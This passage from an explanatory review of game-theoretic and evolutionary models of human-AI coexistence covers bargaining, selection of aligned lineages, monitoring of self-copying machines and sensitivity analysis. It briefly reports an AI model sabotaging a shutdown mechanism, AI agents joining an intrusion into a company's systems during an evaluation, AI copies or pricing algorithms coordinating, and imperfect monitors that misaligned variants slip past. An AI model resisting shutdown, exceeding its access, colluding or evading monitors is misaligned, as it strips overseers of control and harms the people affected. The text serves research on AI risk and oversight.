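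Mohseni repeats the calculation for a grid of values of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. Humans halt wastefully in 65% of cases if the AI does not care about them. The share rises to 86% if the AI's alignment is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the first agreement then gives humans all the resources, so they have more to lose. Wasteful halts disappear only when alignment passes about 0.995. The alternative is a binding commitment, which Mohseni recommends making while humans can still halt the transition.

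### When nobody chooses

In selection models, strategies that do better become more common, and nobody has to understand the game. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models people who copy peers who do better. Pairs share the benefits of joint work, and each person can work unaided, use AI or do nothing. AI saves effort, but its quality falls as more people use it, because later models are trained on its output.

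In one of their examples, everyone works unaided at first and has a payoff of 2.5. The first person to use AI gains almost 0.5, and others follow. Copying stops when half of them use AI, and by then the average payoff has fallen to 2.25. Self-interested people who calculated their payoffs would also end up with half using AI, so the decision rule doesn't change the outcome in this case.

The choice between calculation and selection does matter when AI lineages share a benefit. (A lineage is a model and the later versions derived from it.) Suppose there are two equally large lineages, and that helping humans adds 1.5 percentage points to the growth of both, for example because humans then maintain the power grid better, but lowers the helper's own growth by 1 point. A lineage that calculated its own growth would help, since it gains 0.5 points whatever the other does. But if only one helps,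 it gains 0.5 points and the other gains 1.5. The lineage that doesn't help becomes more common, and selection removes the help even though it made both grow faster. Selection therefore doesn't favour providing a benefit that all lineages share. Repair can favour alignment in Lo and Zhao's model because humans direct more of it to helpful systems.

Mohseni finds a similar problem among AIs that all care about humans to some degree. Each benefits when another gives resources to humans, and those that give less grow faster. If even one AI with resources is not aligned enough, the human share eventually falls to or below the level that matches living standards before AI.

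Punishment can stop misaligned systems from spreading. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned systems and take half of their resources, the average penalty is 15% and misaligned systems still spread. If monitors catch 50%, the penalty is 25% and they die out. A calculating AI would weigh the same numbers, but a credible threat could deter it before monitors had punished any system, whereas selection works only through penalties that monitors impose.

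**Hawk-Dove.** In the earlier example, the prize was 4 and the penalty for losing a fight was 10, which led to a stable mixture of 40% hawks. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof also conclude that the game predicts a balanced mixture. That holds if everyone belongs to one population and meets at random. If humans meet only AIs and AIs meet only humans, the mixture is unstable. For example, when 41% of humans are hawks, AI doves average 1.18 and AI hawks 1.13, so AI doves spread. More AI doves make it safer for humans to be hawks, so human hawks spread too, until all humans are hawks and all AIs are doves.

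The opposite outcome is also possible. If 30% of each side are hawks at first and AI behaviour adapts ten times as fast as human behaviour, hawks spread on both sides, but the AI side passes 40% hawks first. From then on, human doves do better than human hawks, and AI eventually takes every prize. Two calculating players could settle on either of these outcomes, or each could play hawk 40% of the time. Selection between two populations rules out that mixture, and the faster side has the advantage even though its payoffs are no better.

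### Matching the rule to the AI system

Calculation suits an AI that makes long-term plans and anticipates how others will respond. Salib and Goldstein limit their model to such systems with roughly human-level power. One way to test whether an AI calculates is to describe a new penalty or reward to it and see whether its behaviour changes before it experiences any consequences. Another is to tell it which round is the last. A calculating AI should then cooperate less, unless it cares about the other party or about keeping its word. Researchers would have to vary the stakes and the wording, because a language model may recognise a textbook game and repeat the textbook answer.

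Repeated play also requires memory, or a reputation that others can check, and a reason to care about later rounds. If a patient AI cares only about its own future, and its developer has a one in eight chance of replacing it before each new round, its w is 0.875. This is just high enough to sustain peace when the payoff from peace is 1.5. If the AI cares equally about successors with the same goals, replacement need not lower w. Experiments could test whether an AI gives up an immediate gain to benefit a successor, and whether that depends on the successor sharing its goals.

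Selection suits populations of AI systems that developers copy, modify and retire, even if no individual system plans ahead. A modeller needs evidence that the systems differ in how much they help humans, that new versions inherit this difference, and that it affects how many copies people run. Records of which systems companies keep, adapt or drop could provide this evidence. If developers deliberately retire unhelpful systems, the model needs one rule for how developers choose and another for how AI behaviour spreads as a result.

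Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that selection models usually represent AI as simple agents with fixed rules. Even simple agents can affect how people behave. In one experiment the paper describes, a few bots that behaved randomly helped people coordinate on a network. But language-model agents can change their behaviour in response to others, and agents owned by the same company may act together. Han and colleagues propose experiments that vary the proportion of AI agents, how transparent they are and whether they coordinate. They consider the link between such short experiments and long-run evolution an open problem, so a decision rule's long-run predictions would remain uncertain even if it matched laboratory behaviour well.

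## Deciding who counts as one party

A model with one variable for AI assumes that all AI systems affect humans in the same way, or at least that the mix of systems never changes. A model with one AI player also assumes that all the systems follow a single decision. Modellers make the same assumptions about humanity, and doing so can make their long-run predictions wrong even if their totals and averages are right.

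### Copies that act separately or together

The AI population in Lo and Zhao's model consists of instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. For their main results, they assume that the instances in a lineage decide independently whether to help humans. In an appendix, they consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances in a lineage take the same action.

Suppose failures occur in 5% of AI generations, helping costs an AI 10% of its resources, and humans restore every helpful instance and no self-directed ones. The aligned share that selection favours then depends on AI's own repair capacity:

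| AI's repair capacity relative to humans' | Aligned share, independent copies | Aligned share, coordinated copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.53 or more | 0 | 0 |

Independent copies can hedge, because the helpful ones recover after a failure and the self-directed ones grow faster the rest of the time. Coordinated copies have to choose one strategy. A lineage that always helps gives up 10% of its growth in 19 generations out of 20, so it outgrows a lineage that never helps only if human repair multiplies its survivors in the twentieth by at least 1/0.9^19, or 7.4. Repair multiplies them by 1.1/0.1 = 11 at a ratio of 0.1, but by only 4.3 at a ratio of 0.3. Above a ratio of about 0.16, the lineage that never helps grows faster.

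Coordination among AI copies therefore helps humans at a ratio of 0.1 and hurts them at 0.3. Suppose humans need an aligned share of 0.5 to keep growing once AI is abundant. At a ratio of 0.1, they then survive only if the copies coordinate. If the required share is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.3, they survive only if the copies act independently.

Humans also need to be better at recognising helpful systems when copies are coordinated. Even if AI cannot repair itself at all, humans must be right at least 75% of the time for selection to favour some alignment among independent copies, and at least 89% of the time among coordinated copies.

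The full alignment in the right-hand column may not last if coordinated lineages compete with lineages of independent copies. At a ratio of 0.1, a lineage of independent copies with an aligned share of 0.41 grows about 2% faster per AI generation than a coordinated lineage that always helps. Over fifty AI generations, its numbers roughly triple relative to the coordinated lineage. The coordinated lineage would need some other advantage to survive.

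Copies with the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) do not necessarily act as one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a copy's goals may refer to itself, such as keeping this particular copy running, and then it need not care whether other copies succeed. The evidence so far suggests that at least some models do care. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments, and then told the model that no other copy of it existed. *How to Count AIs* takes the results as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers ask a model whether an identical deployment elsewhere is itself, and whether it would accept being shut down and replaced by that deployment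 or by an unrelated model.

Repeated trials could also measure coordination without asking a model anything. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single episode cannot show whether the agents acted independently. If each agent had a 58% chance of joining regardless of the others, almost every repeat would involve between 650 and 750 agents, whereas if they all acted together, each repeat would involve all of them or none.

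### Machines that make copies of themselves

Differences between AI systems can matter even if no system plans or wants anything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms run machines on a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine's software determines how many times the machine copies itself before it starts making goods for people.

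Suppose an ordinary machine produces three units of output: one replacement for itself and two units of goods. If all machines are like this, competition among firms produces the most goods the economy can sustain. Now suppose a copying error creates a variant that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 1.9 units of goods.

If buyers can read the software, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then give these machines less electricity, and they do not spread. But if all machines sell for the same price, the ones that copy themselves too much spread even when buyers can tell them apart.

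If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, the variant gets as much electricity as the others and gains on them by 10% per machine generation. Starting from one machine in a million, it matches them in number after about 145 generations. In the only stable state, machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets allocate resources efficiently. This outcome occurs even though people own the firms and the electricity and can unplug any machine.

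Ely and Szentes also prove that monitoring does not prevent this unless it is perfect. In their model, buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine's maker produced. Suppose the reading is always within 0.1 of the true number, and large errors are rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). Suppose also that buyers scrap any machine with a reading above 1.1, which no ordinary machine could produce. A variant that makes 1.02 copies loses 2% of them, so its population shrinks slightly. But a variant that makes 1.01 copies loses only 0.5%, so its population still grows by about 0.5% per generation.

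The theorem identifies which states are stable, but not how long an unstable one lasts. Starting from one in a million, the 1.01 variant needs about 2,800 generations to catch up with ordinary machines. If errors were ten times smaller, the fastest-growing variant would need about 276,000 generations. Better monitoring could therefore protect people for a very long time.

The theorem also assumes that buyers treat a machine as ordinary whenever an ordinary machine could have produced its reading. If buyers instead set a stricter limit, which 1% of ordinary machines would fail, about 2.9% of the 1.01 variant's copies would fail it. The variant's numbers would then fall by about 1% per generation relative to ordinary machines, but buyers would have to scrap 1% of good machines.

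Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an economics blog post about an earlier draft, suggests two other changes: rising production costs and a wider choice of contracts between humans and machines. Rising costs would limit the number of machines in the economy, but a variant that made more copies than the others could still replace them. Contracts look more promising, provided they penalise even slight excess copying.

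### AIs that care about humans to different degrees

Averaging can also hide the problem described earlier, that among AIs that all care about humans, those that give less grow faster. Mohseni treats care as a public good, a benefit that all the AIs share, and proves that an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has.

Suppose two AIs each control half of all resources and have alignments of 0.95 and 0.85, where 1 means caring only about humans. Resources in human hands are three times as productive as before AI, so humans need a third of all resources to be as well off as they were. If an AI can turn all the resources into 10 units of its own goal, the more aligned AI wants humans to have 58% of them and the less aligned one wants humans to have 18%.

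The more aligned AI gives its entire half to humans. Since humans then have 50%, the less aligned AI gives nothing. It reinvests its half and grows, while the other AI stays the same size. Once the less aligned AI has doubled its resources, the human share has fallen to a third. The share keeps falling until it reaches 18%, which leaves people about 35% worse off than before AI.

A modeller who replaced the two AIs with one of average alignment, 0.90, would predict that humans get 33% and are almost exactly as well off as before AI. But in the long run, the less aligned AI determines the outcome. If its alignment were 0.92 instead of 0.85, humans would get 41% and be better off than before AI.

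Mohseni notes an exception when all the AIs are equally aligned, because each can give the same fraction of its resources without any gaining on the others. An agreement to give equal fractions could also protect humans when alignment differs, but the less aligned AI would do better by refusing. Large enough penalties on the less generous AIs could also reverse the result, as in the earlier example of monitoring.

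Several AIs can be better for humans than one if they compete for human help. In the earlier bargaining example, the AI could produce half as much alone as with human help. Humans ended up with 29% of the resources and a payoff of 0.58, below the 0.63 they had before AI. Mohseni shows that if humans could work with only one of several such AIs, the AIs would bid against each other until the human share reached 50%, for a payoff of 0.78. But if each AI could produce 90% as much alone as with human help, it would offer at most 10%, and humans would do better to refuse.

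This competition requires the AIs to bargain separately, and the number of AI companies is a poor guide to how many separate parties there are. Mohseni warns that copies of one model, or the AIs of one developer, may bargain as one party. Even unrelated AIs may not compete. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated games, and they cite similar evidence from German petrol stations. AI agents that can read each other's source code could even cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each can make its cooperation depend on the other's program.

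### Which humans have leverage

If AI depends on something humans supply, a model with a single human player gives all of humanity the resulting bargaining power. Mohseni shows that this power may belong to very few people. Suppose several identical human groups can supply the input, and the AI buys from whichever asks for the least. If one group asks for a payoff of 0.58, another can offer the same input for 0.57. The undercutting stops only at the disagreement payoff, which was 0.32 in the bargaining example, so every group ends up there however much the AI needs the input.

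The problem remains even if the groups differ. If their disagreement payoffs were 0.20, 0.32 and 0.45, the group with 0.20 would win and receive at most 0.32, because the group with 0.32 would undercut anything higher. All three groups would still have lower payoffs than before AI.

Leverage therefore requires a chokepoint, an input that the AI cannot get from anyone else. A coalition could create one by jointly controlling the supply, but each member could gain by selling on its own at a slightly lower price. Controls on chips and data centres can also provide leverage, but that leverage belongs to whoever runs the controls.

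Mohseni works through an example in which 5% of people control what the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, this elite gets a higher payoff than before AI until the AI can produce 92% as much alone as with human help. For the other 95% of people to stay above their earlier payoff, alignment must be 0.81 when the AI can produce 50% as much alone, and 0.96 when it can produce 90%. The average human needs an alignment of just 0.73 at the 50% level. If alignment were 0.75 at that level, a model of the average human would therefore predict that people gain from AI, even though 95% of them lose.

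The chokepoint is only one cause of this gap. Mohseni assumes that in a conflict the elite would lose 20% of its earlier payoff and everyone else would lose 80%, and that the elite has more than twice the bargaining power. If everyone had the elite's bargaining power and percentage losses from conflict, the majority would need no alignment at 50% either. Competition among suppliers is one reason to expect the majority to have less bargaining power, but a modeller would need evidence for the size of the difference.

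Rewarding helpful AI can also divide humans, since in Lo and Zhao's model the practice can die out unless enough people already take part.

### When one party is good enough

Splitting one party into several makes a model harder to solve and check. The competition equations require two numbers to describe how two parties affect each other, but 90 for ten parties. Few of these could be measured, so a more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. Lo and Zhao defend their assumption of independent copies as a way to keep the model tractable, but accept that coordination between copies, or choices by the organisations that deploy AI, could change the results.

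Some groups also act as one party. A state can ban exports of a critical input and punish companies that break the ban. A firm can run thousands of copies of a model and update them all at once. Law can create such a party too. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal entity called an A-corp that would contain an AI's copies, so that the law could govern them whether or not they care about one another.

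A modeller can test the assumption in a population growth model by splitting one party in two and rerunning the model. This example uses the competition equations with two types of AI that start equally common. Each type slows the other's growth as much as its own, and humans slow the growth of both half as much. The standard type has a = 0.5 and a carrying capacity of 1.

| How the other type of AI differs | Long-run H, one AI party with average values | Long-run H, two types |
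|---|---|---|
| it does not | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| more harmful to humans (a = 1.2) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| carrying capacity 10% higher | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| both | 0.19 | 0 |

If the two AI types differ only in harm, the prediction stays accurate, because the mix remains half and half and the average harm is still correct. If they differ only in carrying capacity, the mix changes, but this matters little because both types are equally harmful. If they differ in both, the predicted outcome changes from coexistence to human extinction. If AI's maximum growth rate is 20% a year, the more harmful type takes about 230 years to go from half of the AI population to 99%, so a single AI variable could still be adequate for a forecast covering the next decade.

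For models in which the parties make decisions, the equivalent test of whether a group counts as one party is whether any member would gain by acting against the group, and whether the others could stop it. A country that controls its only chip exporter may pass. Ten countries that can each supply the same chips would pass only if they could detect and punish a member that sold separately.

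## Choosing parameter ranges and reading the results

After choosing the equations, the decision rule and the parties, a modeller still has to choose parameter values. For most human-AI models nobody has measured these, so the modeller chooses a range for each and looks at how the result varies. Two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same model because they chose different ranges or explored them differently.

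Lo and Zhao's model is simple enough to show how. Suppose AI cannot repair itself and humans offer it nothing except repair after a failure. The aligned share that selection favours is then

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, c is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping, and s is accuracy: humans restore helpful instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. For humans to keep growing, this share has to exceed the required share.

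Lo and Zhao chose these ranges, and split accuracy into two parts:

| Parameter | Baseline range | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure, p | 0.1% to 5% | 0.7% |
| Cost of helping, c | 2% to 50% | 10% |
| Chance that humans restore an instance they classify as aligned | 50% to 100% | 75% |
| Chance of misclassifying an instance | 0% to 30% | 15% |
| Required aligned share | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 |

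The middle values for p and c are geometric midpoints, so a cost of 10% is five times the lowest cost and a fifth of the highest. The middle values for restoration and misclassification give an accuracy of 67.5%.

### Varying one parameter at a time

The most common procedure starts from a central case and moves each parameter to the end of its range while the others stay put. Here each one moves to its most favourable value:

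| Change from the middle values | p/c | Amount subtracted | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0 |
| p rises to 5% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| c falls to 2% | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0 |
| humans restore every instance they classify as aligned | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0 |
| no misclassification | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0 |
| p rises to 5% and c falls to 2% | 2.50 | 0.88 | 1 |

None of the single changes raises the favoured share above 0, which is still too low when the required share is lowered to 0.1. In the last row, however, frequent failures and cheap help together produce full alignment. A modeller who tested only single changes would miss this and wrongly conclude that humans lose everywhere in these ranges and that no parameter matters.

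This is an interaction, in which the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. Varying one parameter at a time cannot detect interactions, and it leaves most combinations untried. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, show how much is left untried. If each parameter's range is one side of a cube, every point tried lies within the sphere that just touches the cube's faces. With three parameters, the sphere fills about half of the cube. With five, as here, it fills 16%, and with ten, 0.25%. The corners, where several parameters are extreme together, always lie outside the sphere.

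Varying one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear. Few models in this field are, but the method remains popular. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% varied one input at a time, while 41% varied inputs together. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers that put a value on flexibility in investment projects. Two thirds of them varied one input at a time, and only four used a method that analyses all the inputs together.

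### Sampling all the parameters at once

A modeller can instead draw a random value for every parameter, run the model, and repeat this many times. Lo and Zhao did this with 400,000 draws for each of several scenarios. The favoured aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of the baseline draws.

They then relaxed the ranges in humans' favour, treating the two parts of accuracy as one range. For each range, the next table gives the percentage of draws that met the condition when they relaxed only that range and when they relaxed only the other three.

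| Range | Relaxed to | Only this one relaxed | The other three relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 1% to 10% | 11.9% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy | restoration 90% to 100%, misclassification 0% to 5% | 10.4% | 62.9% |
| Cost of helping | 0.5% to 5% | 20.1% | 66.4% |
| Required share | 0.02 to 0.20 | 5.5% | 88.9% |

With all four relaxed, the condition held in 99.7% of draws. Adding up the four separate gains would have predicted only 41%.

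The parameters interact because a draw must meet several conditions for human growth to be sustained. Improving accuracy alone raises the percentage of draws with any alignment from 7.9% to 48.5%. But the favoured share can never exceed p/c, and p/c is above the required share in only 13.4% of those draws, so most of the new alignment is too weak to sustain human growth. Once failures are more frequent and the cost of help is lower, accuracy becomes the main obstacle. The ranking of the parameters therefore depends on the starting ranges. Relaxing the cost range helps humans most when the other ranges are at baseline, but when all four are relaxed, restoring the baseline range for accuracy harms them most.

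Lo and Zhao also tried changing the incentives. In the baseline, humans help AI only after failures. Suppose that in normal times they also reward the instances they judge to be aligned. The condition then holds in 10.7% of draws if the reward is 5% of the resources an instance normally generates, and in 36.4% if it is 20%, which is more than any single change of range achieved. The reward works even if failures are very rare. If humans judge alignment with 90% accuracy, a helpful instance receives the reward 90% of the time and a self-directed one 10% of the time. With the 20% reward, the helpful instance therefore gains an average of 16% of normal resources over the self-directed one, and selection favours full alignment whenever helping uses 16% or less.

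The baseline assumes that AI cannot repair itself, which biases the results in favour of humans. If AI's repair capacity were a tenth of the human capacity, selection would favour zero alignment in 95% of the baseline draws.

### Why 2.4% is not a probability

The 2.4% is the share of parameter combinations in which humans survive, within ranges that Lo and Zhao chose and describe as illustrative. They explicitly reject reading it as the probability that humans survive. For the chance of failure in particular, they know of no historical record of events that match the model's definition. If they had started with the relaxed ranges, the headline number would have been 99.7%.

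With 400,000 draws, the random error in the 2.4% is only about 0.02 percentage points. More draws would make the estimate of the box's share even more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the box covers the right parameter values.

Even with the parameter ranges fixed, the result can double depending on how the modeller distributes the draws within them. Lo and Zhao's baseline uses a log-uniform distribution for p and c, which makes a value between 1% and 2% as likely as one between 2% and 4%. Switching to a uniform distribution, which makes every percentage point equally likely, raises the proportion of draws with p above 2.5% from 18% to 51%, which favours alignment. But it also cuts the proportion with a cost below 5% from 28% to 6%, which works against alignment. Overall, the baseline result falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. Using a log-uniform distribution for the required share raises the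 baseline result to 3.2%, as does using one for the two parts of accuracy.

Meeting the condition also does not by itself show that humans and AI will coexist. Lo and Zhao prove that both populations grow when the favoured share exceeds the required share, but they assume that AI can outgrow humans without human help. An AI that cannot repair itself does not satisfy this assumption, so the 2.4% is only the share of draws with enough alignment, whether or not both populations persist.

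The exercise is more useful for showing which conditions lead to which outcomes than for forecasting. With perfect accuracy, the condition reduces to p, the failure rate per AI generation, being greater than the required share times c, the cost of helping. If the required share is 0.5 and c is 10%, failures have to occur in more than 5% of AI generations, and 5% is the top of the baseline range. If c is 2%, a failure rate above 1% is enough. Readers who disagree with Lo and Zhao's ranges can put in other values and see whether the result changes.

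Modellers can also choose ranges to suit a conclusion. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide spread of results, which tempts people to narrow the input ranges. They add that in disputes over regulation, companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty and regulators tend to play it down. A modeller can reduce the temptation to adjust the ranges by writing down the reason for each limit before running the model.

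### Dividing the variation among the parameters

Sampling shows the spread of results but not which parameters produce it. For a yes-or-no outcome, Kozlova and Yeomans recommend Monte Carlo filtering, which sorts the draws into successes and failures and compares the inputs of the two groups. In Lo and Zhao's baseline, for example, p/c is above 0.1 in every draw that meets the condition, but in only 41% of all draws. A parameter that looks the same in both groups may still matter in combination with others, so combinations such as p/c are worth filtering on too.

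Sobol indices show how much each parameter contributes to the variance of the results, a standard measure of how widely they are spread. A parameter's first-order index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned its true value. Its total index is the fraction that would remain, on average, if one learned the true values of all the other parameters, so it includes every interaction in which the parameter takes part.

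Suppose humans survive only if failures are frequent and the cost of help is low, and each condition holds in 10% of draws, independently of the other, so that humans survive in 1% of draws. If survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Learning that failures are frequent raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, and learning that they are rare lowers it to zero. The variance of those revised chances is 0.0009, so the first-order index for failures is 0.0009/0.0099, or 9%. The index for cost is also 9%. The other 82% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two, so each parameter's total index is 9% + 82%, or 91%.

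The total indices show that both parameters matter, even though their first-order indices are small. However, the total indices add up to 182% because they count the interaction twice. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes a third measure, the Shapley value, which was originally a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. It splits each interaction equally among the parameters involved, which here gives 50% each.

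Sobol indices have blind spots of their own:

- They have no sign, so a large index does not reveal whether raising the parameter helps humans or harms them. For that, the modeller has to plot the results against the parameter.
- They change with the ranges. If failures were frequent in half of the draws instead of a tenth, the first-order index for cost would jump from 9% to 47%, although nothing about cost had changed.
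- They can take many runs to estimate. In Francom and Nachtsheim's example, a ten-parameter model of how materials respond to strain, one standard method was unreliable with 1,000 runs. Fitting a fast approximation to the 1,000 runs and analysing that instead gave results that matched two million runs of the model itself. Small human-AI models usually run fast enough to make this unnecessary.

These procedures test only the inputs that the modeller varies, so they can detect structural sensitivity only if those inputs include alternative curve shapes.

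### Parameters that move together

Lo and Zhao drew each parameter independently, as most people do. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) lists the usual reasons for this: simplicity, lack of information and expediency. But assuming independence can affect the results as much as the choice of ranges. In the example above, humans survive in 1% of draws if frequent failures and cheap help are independent. If the two always occur together, humans survive in 10% of draws, and if they never occur together, humans survive in none. The range and distribution of each parameter are the same in all three cases.

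Sobol indices also become hard to interpret when inputs depend on one another. If frequent failures and cheap help always occur together, knowing either one is enough to predict the outcome, so both first-order indices are 100%. But both total indices are zero, because once one input is known, the other adds no information. Shapley values assign 50% to each input, and Francom and Nachtsheim recommend them for dependent inputs.

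Mohseni's bargaining model has a pair of parameters for which this makes a large difference. One is AI capability, κ, which is how much of its own goal the AI can achieve with one unit of resources. The other is human productivity, which determines x, the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before AI. Suppose the AI no longer needs humans for anything. Leaving them x then costs it κx of its own goal and gives humans a payoff of 0.632, their level before AI. If the AI puts weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its goal, it gains from this only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κx. The alignment required is therefore at least

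κx/(κx + 0.632)

This lower bound holds however the two sides bargain. In the version of the model used here, x is 1 divided by human productivity, so the bound depends only on the ratio of capability to productivity:

| AI capability κ | Productivity stays at 4 (x = 0.25) | Productivity rises in proportion, from 4 at κ = 10 | Productivity always equals κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
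| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

As the AI grows more capable, it has to become almost perfectly aligned if human productivity stays constant, but the bound on required alignment does not rise if productivity keeps pace with the AI. When the AI has all the bargaining power, the exact requirement is somewhat higher than the bound, at 0.87 in the top row of the first two columns and 0.73 throughout the last column, but it follows the same pattern.

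In the parameter sweep described earlier, Mohseni varied capability from 1 to 10,000 and human productivity from 1.5 to 100, independently and on log scales. Capability is above 100 in half of the combinations, so productivity is below capability in at least half of them. These ranges make near-perfect alignment look necessary more often than it would if capability and productivity rose together.

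### Are AI goals insatiable?

Whether productivity keeps pace is part of a larger dispute over what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans would get from that unit at their pre-AI standard of living.

One argument for the premise is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems or make money can always use another data centre. Mohseni also argues that human needs can shrink only so far. If so, x should eventually stop falling while κ continues to rise. Diminishing returns would not necessarily refute the premise, because capability could grow faster than returns diminish.

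One reply is that an AI's goal might be satiable. An AI that wanted to run a power grid reliably would have little use for resources beyond what the grid needed. Another reply is that a richer economy could make humans so cheap to support that even a weakly aligned AI would do it. Mohseni accepts that the premise could be false and that the required alignment would then stay below a fixed level. The argument about open-ended goals also supports only part of the premise. It implies that extra resources are always of some use to the AI, but not that their value to the AI keeps growing relative to their value to humans.

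Mohseni tested how much depends on this by solving every combination again with a goal whose value does not grow with capability:

| | Goal value grows with capability | Goal value does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that require alignment of 0.9 or more | 42% | 0% |
| Median alignment required when AI is strong in all three respects | 0.984 | 0.511 |
| Combinations that require no alignment | 36.8% | 36.8% |

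The second row covers the 294 combinations in which the AI hardly needs humans, can do them great harm and has most of the bargaining power. The premise therefore determines whether alignment has to be nearly perfect, but not how often humans need no alignment. The same pattern appears in Mohseni's rank correlations, which measure how consistently two quantities rise together on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between capability and required alignment is 0.38 with the premise and zero without it.

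A satiable AI might still resist correction. In a 2024 essay that Mohseni cites, Barnett argues that an AI with a bounded goal has little reason to harm humans, because satisfying them takes few resources. Mohseni agrees if humans care only about consumption, but not if they also value the ability to correct the AI. Suppose control makes up half of the human payoff and the AI otherwise achieves its goal completely. If full control gives humans a 20% chance of correcting the AI, it needs an alignment of at least 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 to leave them in control. If the chance is 90%, it needs at least 0.64. Better oversight thus raises the required alignment, but the requirement does not approach 1 as capability grows.

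### Checking the units

A parameter can also change because the modeller measures it differently. Lo and Zhao's p is the chance of failure per AI generation, and they allow a generation to last anywhere from three months to a year. If p is 5%, there is about one failure every twenty years with one-year generations, and about one every five years with three-month generations. The same range for p can therefore represent yearly failure rates that differ by a factor of four.

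The ratio p/c, the most alignment that repair alone can sustain, changes too. Suppose a generation lasts a year, p is 5% and c is 10%, so the limit is 0.5. If the modeller redefines a generation as six months, p falls to about 2.5%, but the change in c depends on what the cost represents. If helping still takes 10% of an AI's resources in every generation, the limit falls to 0.25. If the 10% was the loss of growth over a whole year, c falls to about 5.1% and the limit barely changes, at 0.49. With a required share of 0.3, humans keep growing only in the second case. A modeller who changes the length of a generation therefore has to recalculate both p and c.

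Alignment in Mohseni's model has no natural unit either. Suppose the AI's goal is profit, and the modeller counts it in dollars, with κ = 10 and x = 0.25. Alignment must then be at least 0.80. If the modeller counts in cents instead, κ becomes 1,000 and the minimum rises to 0.997, although the AI and its situation are the same. Mohseni warns that a value such as α = 0.9 has meaning only relative to a choice of units, and uses α only for claims that hold in any fixed units, such as the claim that the required alignment approaches 1.

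An exchange rate avoids the ambiguity. With profit in dollars, an AI with α = 0.9 would give up at most $9 per unit of human payoff, or $5.69 to provide the 0.632 that humans had before AI. Leaving humans the share they need costs the AI $2.50, so it would leave them that share. With profit in cents, the same AI has α = 0.999. If a modeller switched to cents but kept α at 0.9, the modelled AI would give up at most 9 cents per unit of human payoff and would not leave humans enough.

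## Finding tipping points and judging whether to believe them

Sampling many parameter values shows how often an outcome occurs, but not where one outcome replaces another or whether moving a parameter back would undo the change. To find out, a modeller changes one parameter gradually and tracks the equilibria. A bifurcation is a change in their number or stability as the parameter passes a critical value. It is a tipping point only if a small step past that value leads to a very different long-run outcome.

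### Three kinds of bifurcation

In a transcritical bifurcation, two equilibria meet and exchange stability. The simplest example is dA/dt = A(g − A), where A is the size of the AI population and g is its growth rate when it is very small. The population dies out if g is negative and settles at A = g if g is positive. As g increases, the long-run value of A therefore stays at zero until g = 0, then rises steadily without a jump.

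In a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable equilibrium approach each other, merge and vanish. Suppose H is human income and AI diverts a fixed amount q per unit of time, so that dH/dt = H(1 − H) − q:

| Amount diverted, q | Stable H | Unstable H | Recovery rate after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.2475 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
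| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| above 0.25 | none | none | – |

The unstable H is the lowest income from which humans can recover. Plotted against q, the two branches form a sideways U. Past the point where they meet, H falls to zero.

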